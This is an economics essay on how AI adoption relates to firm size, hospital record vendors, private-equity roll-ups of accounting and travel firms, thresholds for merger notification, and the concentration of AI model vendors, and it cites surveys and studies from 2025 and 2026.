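Record vendors now have a strong reason to sell AI themselves. The number of hospitals affected by new record contracts fell by 40% in 2025, partly because hospitals put money into AI and other tools they expected to bring quicker returns. Oracle Health has introduced an AI agent for clinicians, and in August 2025 it launched a new record system built around AI and voice commands.

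Outside suppliers still compete, and several sell tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Epic lists compatible tools in an online catalogue called Showroom. But these tools have to read from and write to the hospital's record system, so their suppliers depend on a company that may also be a competitor.

Suppose an outside supplier's tool saves a hospital $300 a month for each doctor. The tool costs $100 and connecting it to the record system costs another $40, so the hospital gains $160. The record vendor's own tool saves only $250 and also costs $100, but it needs no separate connection, so the hospital would gain $150. The hospital chooses the outside tool. If the record vendor raises the cost of connecting by $20 or cuts its own price by $20, the hospital chooses the vendor's tool, even though it saves less.

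A record vendor may be able to keep hospitals from signing with competitors before it has a finished product. CureIS alleges that Epic tried to do this by promoting forthcoming products that did not exist. A hospital that expects its record vendor to offer a similar tool next year has little reason to sign a long contract with another company now.

Many hospitals would still welcome a bundle. Meditech's customers have told KLAS that they want broader capabilities so that they can drop other suppliers' products, such as those for managing hospital capacity. A bundle leaves the hospital with fewer contracts to manage and makes one company responsible when something breaks. But the hospital then has fewer alternatives to compare with the vendor's AI, and if it changed record systems, it would have to replace its AI tools too.

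If every hospital used the AI tool that came with its record system, the HHI for such tools would be about 2,700, the same as for record systems, however good outside suppliers' products were. AI could also slow the shift to Epic, because many Oracle Health customers are waiting to see whether Oracle's new system works before deciding whether to leave.

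## Statistics on AI use, firm size and market concentration

The largest American firms are nearly twice as likely to use AI as the smallest, but below about 50 employees size makes almost no difference. The figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026:

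| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

If accounting follows the national pattern, a practice with 40 staff is hardly more likely to use AI than one with four. Size matters more for hospital chains and banks.

AI use began to rise later among small firms than among larger ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. By October, AI use had risen by three or four percentage points in both groups, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

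The level depends heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, recounts. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the survey. That is well above the 15% at which concentration peaks in Firooz and colleagues' model, though the broader question still counts firms whose costs AI has barely touched. (Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may distort later figures.)

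Other sources give much higher rates. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, so they describe Ramp's customers, not American businesses in general. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, with higher rates at younger and more productive firms.

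Counting firms also gives a two-person office the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use in the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Larger firms adopt AI more in other rich countries too. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found in 15 OECD countries that this was not because large firms are in the sectors that use AI most.

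### Large adopters use it less per employee

A firm that buys AI may still use little of it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of OpenAI's chatbot, to the finances of listed American companies. All of the researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors, so they had records that outsiders don't have.

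The median AI adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had $210 million and 424 employees. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. The gaps were slightly wider, at 7.2 and 11.3 points, when the researchers ranked companies within their industry.

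These differences are large, because adopters make up only about 3% of the companies in the data. The true differences are probably larger, since the researchers included only a random sample of adopters, to protect commercially sensitive information, and did not sample non-adopters in the same way. A "non-adopter" may be a heavy user of another vendor's AI, so the study mainly describes which companies buy this product from OpenAI.

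Among adopters, however, larger companies had a smaller share of staff active in a given week, and they sent fewer messages and generated less text per employee. This lower use affects the cost gap. In a hypothetical example where every active user saves 5% of their working time, a chain with 10,000 staff and 2,000 active users saves 1% of its staff time, while a practice with 20 staff and 12 active users saves 3%. The practice therefore cuts its unit costs by more, even though the chain was more likely to adopt.

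The companies that used ChatGPT most intensively had higher revenue and market value per employee than light users of similar size in the same industry. Companies that had previously spent more on selling and administration, which economists use as a rough measure of organisational know-how, were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. If firms that already do well adopt AI sooner and use it more, simply comparing adopters' profits with other firms' will overstate AI's effect on profits.

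### Profit margins at the most advanced adopters

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest estimate of an advantage from AI. The researchers collected the passages about AI in the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and used a language model to score each company's AI use in each year. Scores range from 1, for no sign of current use, to 5, for AI that runs through the whole business and is central to its strategy and financial performance. Best Buy got a 2 for 2024, when it trained shop staff in AI, and Fiserv got a 3 for using AI in customer service and fraud prevention. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Two-thirds of these high scorers were technology companies.

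Outside technology, net profit margins were 12.6 percentage points higher at a score of 5 than at a score of 1, after adjusting for each company's usual margin and for the year. At scores of 2 and 3, margins were about 2 to 3 points lower than at a score of 1, but only the difference at a score of 3 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Yu and colleagues call this pattern a J-curve, in which a company first pays for data systems and retraining and goes through disruption, then sees gains later.

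A firm can increase its margin by raising prices as well as by cutting costs. The target in the earlier takeover example sells at 110 a unit and spends 100, so its margin is 9.1%. That margin would rise by 12.6 percentage points if its cost fell to about 86, or if it raised its price to about 128 with its cost unchanged. Yu and colleagues found no link between AI and revenue per employee, which should usually rise if AI lets each employee get much more done.

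Selection could also produce a J-curve even if AI had no effect on profits. In a made-up example, 100 companies run AI pilots, and by chance margins then rise by 5 points at half of them and fall by 5 points at the other half. The companies whose margins rose use the extra money to extend AI to the whole business, while the others stop at the pilot. A researcher who compares them afterwards finds a 5-point loss at the pilot stage and a 5-point gain at full adoption.

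Adjusting for each company's usual margin doesn't solve this, because the good luck coincides with the AI adoption. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that successful companies can better afford AI, that good managers may improve both profits and technology, and that a company may adopt AI because it already expects demand to grow. The scoring adds another bias, because a company earns a 5 partly by describing AI as central to its financial performance, and companies with falling profits are less likely to write that.

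The 12.6-point advantage also depends on few companies, since only 19 outside technology reached a score of 5. Without the adjustments for company and year, margins at a score of 5 were 2.9 points lower than at a score of 1, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The advantage therefore comes from companies that improved on their own past results. Some of them may have been young firms that stopped losing money as they grew, as many do without AI. In a similar analysis of stock-market valuations, dropping two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, shrank the estimate for a score of 5 from −23% to −13%.

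Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. For a unit that costs 100 to produce, that would save about 1.4, compared with the cost gap of 20 in the takeover example, though gains could differ widely between firms. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for large and small firms.

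Calvino and colleagues found that firms using AI were more productive than others, but part of the lead came from better-educated staff, stronger computing skills and more digital ways of working. That part could last, because a rival can rent an AI model more easily than it can replace its workforce. But it may have existed before the firms adopted AI, in which case cheaper AI would do little to widen it. None of these studies follows early adopters long enough after their rivals adopt AI to show whether an advantage from AI lasts.

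### Why leading law firms may adopt less

The most prestigious firms in a trade may have less to gain from AI than their cheaper competitors. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, develop this argument for American law firms. Some clients don't allow their lawyers to use AI, or allow it only on certain matters. In the model, a client expects a benefit *b* from AI on any matter, but also expects to lose a fraction ρ of the matter's value *v* through errors or leaks. The client allows AI only if

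v ≤ b ÷ ρ.

If the benefit is $20,000 and the expected loss is 1% of what is at stake, the client allows AI on cases worth up to $2 million. A firm that mostly handles larger cases can then use AI on little of its work, however much it could spend. Clients who stay with a firm for its reputation also give it less reason to cut costs than clients who could easily go elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this from 41 firms. Those in the top tier for AI integration earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million for those in the bottom tier. The correlation is modest, at 0.32, and the tiers come from a survey of the firms' junior lawyers. Revenue per lawyer also says more about a firm's prices than about its size, so the result is compatible with the census figures, in which large firms adopt more. Whether clients with the most valuable cases really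 do restrict AI more often remains untested. (The researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.)

The same paper explains how a leading firm could lose work to cheaper rivals that use AI and still raise its prices. Suppose a firm's costs are $400 an hour, and it has 20 clients who each want one hour. Ten would pay up to $900 and ten up to $700. The firm charges $700, because

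20 × ($700 − $400) = $6,000,

while at $900 it would keep only ten clients and earn $5,000. Now AI helps a cheaper firm win five of the price-sensitive clients. Charging $700 would bring in only 15 × $300 = $4,500, so the leading firm raises its price to $900. It ends up with half its former clients and a higher markup.

Recent figures are consistent with this account. In 2025, revenue at the 100 highest-earning American law firms grew by 13%, but billable hours grew by only 0.1% at the 50 of those firms in a Thomson Reuters sample. Midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of the year. However, clients had begun moving routine work to cheaper firms before generative AI became widely available, and higher rates may partly reflect a change in the mix of work.

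AI could also let clients do without a lawyer. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share in which at least one party had no lawyer rose from 11.6% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear shift of lawyers from law firms to companies' own legal departments. If clients started doing more of the work themselves, a merged firm would find it harder to raise prices, and buying rivals would be less profitable.

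### AI hiring and concentration before and after 2019

American industries that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2018 also became more concentrated. Babina and co-authors (2024) found this by comparing growth in AI workers' share of staff with growth in concentration. Firooz and colleagues repeated the analysis and extended it to 2025, measuring AI investment by the share of online job advertisements that asked for AI skills. They compared almost 90 industries in each period, controlling for broad sector and for initial sales, employment and wages.

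The table shows the change associated with growth in AI hiring that was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how far industries typically are from the average. I converted the last two rows from logarithms to percentages.

| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| HHI | +30% | +1% |
| Markup | +5% | +4% |

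In two similar industries, the top firms might each have had 30% of sales in 2010. If the first industry's top firm still had 30% in 2018, the pattern predicts about 38% for the top firm in the second, where AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more. In the later period, the estimate for the top firm's share has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way, which rules out another 8-point effect but not a 2-point one.

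Markups, by contrast, rose with AI hiring in both periods, although the evidence for the first period is weaker. Customers therefore may not benefit from lower costs even when the leading firm's market share is stable.

Firooz and colleagues suggest that, as in their model, adoption by smaller firms offset the leaders' gains after 2019. But the kind of AI also changed. They cite Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), who found that cheaper computing had favoured large firms with a lot of data, while the advances behind modern language models helped smaller firms that had used AI less.

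Job advertisements may also have become a less reliable measure of AI use. A firm that rents a finished AI product doesn't have to advertise for AI specialists, and such products became common only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The advertisements therefore probably missed more AI use in the second period than in the first, so a link between AI use and concentration could have continued without showing up in these data.

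Even the result for 2010–2018 does not prove that AI increased concentration, because a leading firm that was growing for other reasons could have used the added revenue to hire more AI specialists. The analysis also can't separate growth through mergers from growth through new customers, since both raise the top firm's share. It covers only listed companies, so it leaves out most of the dental, veterinary and accounting practices that roll-ups buy.

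*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study of firm-level data, separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it. It reports no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. However, AI patenting was associated with faster growth in markups, particularly in information and communication technology, where AI is a product for sale. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated.

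Firooz and colleagues' measure combines AI users and AI developers, because a bank that uses AI and a software company that sells it both advertise for people with AI skills. Part of the earlier link between AI hiring and concentration may therefore have come from firms that develop AI rather than from firms that use it. The OECD has only descriptive evidence on firms' exposure to generative AI, which is the kind most accounting practices would now rent. That evidence suggests opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities.

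### Acquirers with AI skills

Investors respond better to a takeover when the buyer has more AI skills. *When AI Acquires Data* (Fang, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,464 American deals announced between 2009 and 2019, excluding buyers in finance and property. It measured AI skills from employees' LinkedIn profiles. The average buyer had about 1,456 employees, of whom 23 listed an AI skill, while the average target had 291 employees, of whom fewer than four did.

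The researchers mainly measured how the buyer's share price changed from three days before the announcement to three days after, compared with what movements in the wider market would predict. Buyers with more AI skills had higher returns, and they did not pay higher premiums for their targets. The advantage was concentrated in purchases of data-rich companies, which the researchers identified by how often a target's annual report mentioned data-security risks. After buying such companies, firms with strong AI skills also applied for more patents.

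A successful company may find it easier both to hire AI specialists and to choose good targets. Fang and colleagues tried to address this by using the share of AI graduates from nearby universities to predict a buyer's AI skills, and the result held. This method works only if those universities affect returns through AI skills alone, which is doubtful in places such as Seattle or Boston, where a company has many other advantages. The share price also reflects what investors expected in the week of the deal, not whether costs later fell.

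In these deals, the target contributes data that make the buyer's AI more valuable, whereas in the takeover example the buyer gains by applying its cheaper methods to the target's customers. An accounting practice with years of well-organised client records might attract such a buyer even if the practice's costs were already low. Fang and colleagues cite one study closer to the cost-gap argument, by Ma, Ouimet and Simintzi (2025), which found that technologically advanced buyers take over less advanced targets and that routine jobs at the targets then decline.

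*Machine Learning, Diversification, and M&A Performance* (Xia and Walker, 2026) covers American manufacturing acquisitions from 2015 to 2022. Companies with AI capability had better results after acquisitions, mainly when they bought firms in the same industry or a closely related one. Deals within one industry are also the most likely to raise ownership concentration. The pattern in results was strongest when both companies already had AI capability, whereas Jovanovic and Rousseau's theory predicts the largest gains when a very good buyer takes over a very poor target.

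None of this research shows that AI adoption causes more mergers. Fang and colleagues compare actual deals with possible deals that didn't happen, which shows who buys whom but not how many deals take place. If AI doubled the number of takeovers but buyers chose targets in the same way as before, the comparison would give the same result. A difference-in-differences study would test the causal claim more directly by comparing changes in takeovers between industries where AI lowered leading firms' costs a lot and industries where it lowered them little.

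The OECD study does find one frequent kind of acquisition that depends on AI, in which large established companies buy AI start-ups. When the buyer is an AI vendor, the deal can raise vendor concentration without changing who owns any downstream firm.

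## Deals in which investors buy service firms to automate them

Some investors now buy service firms and automate them, instead of selling them AI tools. These AI roll-ups work in four steps:

1. A company builds AI tools for one trade or licenses them from a vendor.
2. It buys firms in that trade that already have clients and staff.
3. It moves their routine tasks to the tools, so that the same staff can serve more clients.
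4. It uses the higher profits, along with investors' money, to buy more firms.

The American venture-capital firm General Catalyst has backed several deals to buy service firms and automate them. General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) argues that a company with good tools earns more by owning service firms than by selling them software. This fits the earlier takeover example, in which a vendor collects 5 per unit for AI that saves 20, while an owner keeps the full 20.

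A roll-up that bought firms only with its profits would grow slowly. Suppose an accounting practice with revenue of $10 million and a profit of $1.5 million costs $9 million to buy. Ten such practices earn $15 million a year, enough to buy 1.7 more. If automation doubles their margin from 15% to 30%, they earn enough to buy 3.3 more a year, before tax, interest and the cost of the tools. An investor with $2 billion could buy 222 at once. In the early years, a roll-up's pace therefore depends mostly on how much money it can raise.

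General Catalyst's companies aim to double profit margins, often to between 30% and 40%. None appears to have published audited results showing that it has. General Catalyst reports that staff who manage homeowners' associations for Long Lake, one of its companies, became 25% to 30% more productive. It also reports that Dwelly, which buys British letting agencies, doubled operating margins at the agencies where it had fully installed its technology. But those may be the agencies where installation went best, and General Catalyst profits if other investors believe the figures.

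Dwelly also says one property manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100, according to PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026). If that held across the business, it would cut the cost of property managers per home by about two-thirds. By comparison, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years.

### Thrive Holdings and OpenAI

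Thrive Holdings is an offshoot of Thrive Capital, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI. *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company owned more than 70 businesses and had raised over $2 billion from SoftBank and others at a $12 billion valuation. Its accounting group, Current, has more than 50 firms and 2,000 professionals. Its other main group, Shield, has about 20 companies that provide IT support. *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes how Shield buys stakes in small IT businesses and then uses AI to resolve support requests.

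In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was taking a stake in Thrive Holdings but did not disclose its size (OpenAI, 2025). It promised to place its research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive's companies, starting with accounting and IT services, and to develop a "repeatable model" for other industries. OpenAI is therefore both a vendor to these companies and a part-owner of their parent.

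Thrive says its tax agents have processed more than 7,000 returns with 98% accuracy and cut preparation time by over 30%. Dina points out that nobody has audited the figures and that Thrive doesn't say what counts as an error. PYMNTS describes the 98% as the best accuracy reached in data entry. It also reports that a pilot at Crete, another accounting group that Thrive backs, processed 7,000 returns with 97% accuracy and cut preparation time by a third.

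If 98% is the share of correct entries, a return with 50 entries has one mistake on average, so somebody still has to check it. The time saved may also be worth less than it sounds. If preparation makes up half the cost of a $300 return, cutting preparation costs by 30% saves $45 before software costs, less than half of the $100 gap in the opening example.

### Long Lake and American Express Global Business Travel

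In May 2026, Long Lake agreed to buy American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), the world's largest business-travel agency. Bloomberg Law's *General Catalyst's Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026) reports a price of $9.50 a share in cash, 60% above the previous closing price. Shareholders approved the deal in August. TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA*, published on 1 October, reports that the purchase was complete and that Amex GBT was leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Long Lake plans to place its AI engineers in Amex GBT's teams. It usually installs its software platform, Nexus, in the firms it buys.

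Days later, Amex GBT announced that Drew Crawley would replace Paul Abbott as chief executive, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Drew Crawley nommé CEO d'Amex GBT, Paul Abbott rejoint Long Lake* (2026). Abbott moved to Long Lake as an operating partner.

The owners of Global Business Travel Group had reasons to sell that had little to do with AI. The company was reportedly exploring a sale by late 2025, after failing to lift its share price, according to Business Travel News. Quartr's *Global Business Travel Group (GBTG) Proxy filing summary* mentions approaches to 64 potential counterparties and several rounds of bidding. American Express expected about $1.5 billion for its 30% stake, according to S&P Global (2026).

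TravelPulse's *Long Lake to Acquire American Express Global Business Travel For $6.3 Billion* lists four large banks that committed to help fund the purchase with loans. The rating agency Fitch warned that Amex GBT might end up with more debt relative to its earnings.

AI seems to be Long Lake's main reason for the purchase, and the 60% premium may partly reflect the savings it expects. But Amex GBT had already told investors in March that AI was raising its margins, so not every later improvement can be attributed to Long Lake. CAPA's *Long Lake to acquire American Express Global Business Travel* (2026) provides a baseline for comparison, with a 2025 net profit of $111 million on revenue of $2,718 million, or about 4%. In Demirer and Karaduman's study of power plants, efficiency improved between five and eighteen months after a takeover. On that schedule, Amex GBT's gains would appear from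 spring 2027, but as a private company it may no longer publish the figures needed to measure them.

Long Lake had mostly bought residential, business and infrastructure services, so its deal for Amex GBT probably didn't combine two travel agencies or raise the HHI for business travel. Amex GBT had raised that HHI in 2025 by buying its rival CWT for $540 million, a purchase that closed only after nearly 18 months of investigations in Britain and the United States.

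### What is driving the accounting mergers

Accounting deals reached a record 194 in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Private equity was the main reason, according to an investment bank cited by Bramwell (2026) in *Accounting Firm M&A Had a Record 2025*. WICPA's *Accounting firm M&A had a record 2025, report finds*, published in July 2026, reports 62 deals so far in 2026, up 14.8%.

Totals vary by source. *Accounting & Tax M&A*, from MarshBerry, a bank that advises on such deals, counts 248 accounting and tax deals in the United States in 2025, up 41.7% from 175. Buyers backed by private capital made 103 of them and independent firms made 92.

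The rise in deals began too early for AI to have started it. MarshBerry dates the upturn to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Deals among investment advisers also rose, from 83 in 2018 to 276 in 2025, according to Fidelity's *A year in review 2025 mergers acquisitions*. InvestmentNews' *Wealth management M&A shattered records in 2025, Berkshire Global Advisors reveals* reports that firms backed by private equity made about 86% of the strategic acquisitions in that industry in 2025.

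Retirement explains why many practices are for sale, but the number of owners reaching retirement age changes too slowly to explain a jump of 26% or 42% in one year. Cheap borrowing is a better explanation for 2025. PitchBook's *2025 Annual Global M&A Report* credits interest-rate cuts with helping to finance large takeovers that year. But accounting deals started to rise in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates, so cheap borrowing can't be the whole explanation either.

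The timing of these deals best fits ordinary private-equity buying. MarshBerry estimates that private equity's share of accounting deals rose from almost nothing in 2018 to over 40% in 2025. The accounting firm Citrin Cooperman is an example of how investors can profit without AI. New Mountain Capital invested in the firm in 2021 at a reported valuation of about $500 million, and in January 2025 a group led by Blackstone agreed to buy a majority stake at a valuation of about $2 billion. MarshBerry attributes the increase in valuation to acquisitions and to the higher prices that investors were paying for large accounting groups.

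A private equity purchase of a service firm may or may not be motivated by AI. A fund may buy firms because it expects AI to raise their margins, and owners may sell because they can't afford the technology. MarshBerry lists the need for scale to pay for technology among the causes of consolidation, alongside ageing owners and investor interest. Other firms turn to AI after making acquisitions. The Information's *Inside a TPG-Backed Accounting Firm's Plans for AI and More Acquisitions* describes Smith + Howard, which grew partly by buying smaller firms and is now exploring how AI could do basic work.

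AI probably matters more in the latest deals than in the earlier ones. CPA Trendlines' *PE Deal Tracker for Feb. 2026* (2026) records 57 deals backed by private equity in the first two months of the year, compared with 18 in the same months of 2025. But AI tools improved while interest rates fell, so the timing can't separate the two causes. Each explanation does make other predictions that researchers could test:

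| Main cause | Which practices sell | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Those with the most routine work | Staff hours per return fall more than at independent practices |
| Retiring owners | Those whose owners are old and have no successor | Costs change little |
| Cheap capital | Many kinds, with similar booms in other trades | Deals decline when interest rates rise |
| Ordinary private-equity buying | Small ones with a low price relative to profit | Investors gain mainly by reselling a larger group |

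Testing them would require the seller's age, the price, the amount borrowed, the date the buyer installed AI, and the staff hours per return before and after. Public deal counts include almost none of this. The best test would compare practices that a roll-up bought with similar practices that rented the same AI and stayed independent. If hours fell equally in both groups, the AI would be useful but would give owners no reason to sell.

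MarshBerry's count offers a possible baseline, since 44 of the 248 targets were pure tax firms. If tax preparation is the easiest accounting work to automate, the share of tax firms should rise as AI becomes a stronger motive for acquisitions. Private-equity funds that invest directly in American accounting firms have so far preferred larger ones that audit banks, insurers and listed companies, according to NASBA's *IFAC Releases New Data on Global Private Equity Activity in Accounting* (2026).

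### How many software choices become one

Independent practices each choose their own software, but once a roll-up owns them, its head office can choose for all of them. OpenAI and Thrive have built a tax agent with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and installed it at Current. Dwelly moves the agencies it buys onto one platform for screening tenants, collecting rent and arranging repairs.

Only 35% of the merged hospitals that Holmgren and Adler-Milstein studied had switched to the buyer's main record vendor within a few years. AI roll-ups will probably standardise faster, because investors buy the firms in order to run them on common tools. Investors can also add an AI agent without replacing the acquired firm's old ledger or tax software, which keeps switching costs down.

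An invented example shows the effect on both kinds of concentration. A city has 50 equal accounting practices, and each of five AI vendors supplies ten of them. A roll-up buys 20 practices, four from each vendor's customers, and moves them all to one vendor. That vendor now supplies 26 practices, or 52%, and the others supply 12% each. The HHI for vendors rises from 2,000 to

52² + 4 × 12² = 3,280.

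The HHI for accounting services rises from 200 to 1,720, because the roll-up has 40% of the market and the other 30 practices still have 2% each. This is below the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market, but the vendor market is far above it.

Ownership links can also influence which vendor a firm chooses. OpenAI's stake gives Thrive a reason to stay with OpenAI's models even if a competitor's models become slightly better or cheaper. Anthropic has formed a joint venture with Blackstone, the private-equity firm Hellman & Friedman and others to help mid-size companies adopt its Claude models, according to the law firm Lowenstein. Blackstone led the purchase of Citrin Cooperman, and Hellman & Friedman has invested in Baker Tilly, another large accounting firm. Neither investor is known to have required its accounting firm to use Claude, but similar links could lead firms with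 different owners to choose the same vendor.

A roll-up can also spread one system across several industries. If Long Lake uses Nexus for both homeowners' associations and business travel, a fault in Nexus could affect both. This shared dependence would not be visible in a measure of vendor concentration for either industry alone.

### Purchases too small to report

American antitrust authorities may never hear of a roll-up's smaller purchases. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires firms to notify the authorities of large mergers and wait 10 to 30 days before closing. Smaller mergers can still be illegal, but the authorities have to discover them on their own.

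In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for merger notification from about $10 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used a difference-in-differences design to compare newly exempt mergers with those large enough to need notification both before and after the change. Within each group, he also compared deals between competitors with other deals. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group but not among the larger deals, which suggests that notification had deterred such mergers. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts the effect of the change at over $50 billion of output in ten years.

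The study left out deals whose price was secret, which are about 60% of the total. Wollmann's follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, examined 73,685 of them and found the same rise in mergers between competitors after 2001. He estimated some of the missing prices from annual reports, in which listed companies must give their total spending on acquisitions. If a company spent $60 million on two firms and announced that one cost $25 million, the other cost $35 million. Most of the hidden prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so the old rules would have required notification of those deals.

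Wollmann estimates that exempt mergers between competitors involved $658 billion of output between the 2001 threshold change and 2011. This figure includes mergers that would have happened under the old threshold. Exempt mergers between competitors were especially common in the kinds of industries that roll-up investors favour, making up 73% of mergers in veterinary care and 79% in legal services.

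These figures don't show that customers suffered. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that Wollmann treats firms as competitors if they share an industry code, even though funeral homes in different states share a code and don't compete. He also points out that the data can't distinguish harmful mergers from harmless ones. Both criticisms are fair, but Wollmann's later research on kidney dialysis partly answers them by including patients' health. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%, and that exempt purchases worsened care when they concentrated ownership.

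The notification threshold has risen with the economy since 2005 and reached $101 million in 2022. A roll-up could therefore buy a hundred practices for $9 million each without notifying the authorities. Rule 801.90 lets the authorities disregard a structure that firms adopt to avoid notification, as HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) discusses. The rule could apply to a buyer that splits one large purchase into several small ones, but probably not to one that makes separate purchases from a hundred unrelated owners.

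Even with notification, a series of small deals can look harmless one at a time. Suppose one chain has 40% of a city's accounting market and 30 practices have 2% each, so the HHI is 1,720. A roll-up buys ten of the small practices one by one. No purchase adds more than 72 points, below the 100 needed for the presumption of harm. But together they add 360 points and raise the HHI to 2,080, so a single merger of all ten would have triggered the presumption.

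Guideline 8 of the 2023 merger guidelines addresses this problem by allowing the authorities to examine a whole series of acquisitions instead of only the latest. The guideline doesn't require firms to report small deals, however, so the authorities may learn of a series only after it has changed the market.

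## How concentrated AI vendors are and how hard they are to leave

Business spending on AI models is about as concentrated as the market for hospital record systems, but a firm can usually leave a model more cheaply than a hospital can leave its record vendor. Most firms reach models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model. Anthropic received 55% of businesses' API spending in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. These shares give an HHI of about

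55² + 31² + 9² ≈ 4,070,

up from about 2,770 a year earlier. For comparison, the three largest record vendors' shares of hospital beds in 2024 give about 3,660.

Other sources disagree about who leads. a16z, another venture-capital firm, surveyed large companies around the start of 2026 and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among customers of Ramp, the corporate-card company, only in April. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI.

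Kharazian also finds that 1% of the businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Shares of spending are therefore weak evidence of which vendor a typical accounting practice or hospital depends on.

### Model makers, hosts and application sellers

A firm may depend on several companies for one AI tool. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the makers that train models from the hosts that run them. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that buys Claude through Google's cloud can switch hosts and keep the model, but it can't get Claude from another maker.

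The companies that lead in making AI models are not always the ones that lead in hosting them. Google has 9% of API spending in Menlo Ventures' figures, but 68% of the organisations in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) use Google Cloud or Google's Gemini models in production, compared with 41% for OpenAI. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023.

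Many firms buy an application whose seller chooses the AI model for them. If sellers pick model makers in proportion to the spending shares Menlo Ventures reports, two sellers chosen at random will use the same maker about 41% of the time (0.55² + 0.31² + 0.09² ≈ 0.41). Their customers may not notice the overlap. In VentureBeat's survey, 27% of the organisations that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight (available for anyone to download and run).

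Open-weight models processed 19% of American businesses' tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors measure use) but accounted for 4% of what those businesses spent on models, because they are cheaper. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo Ventures' survey.

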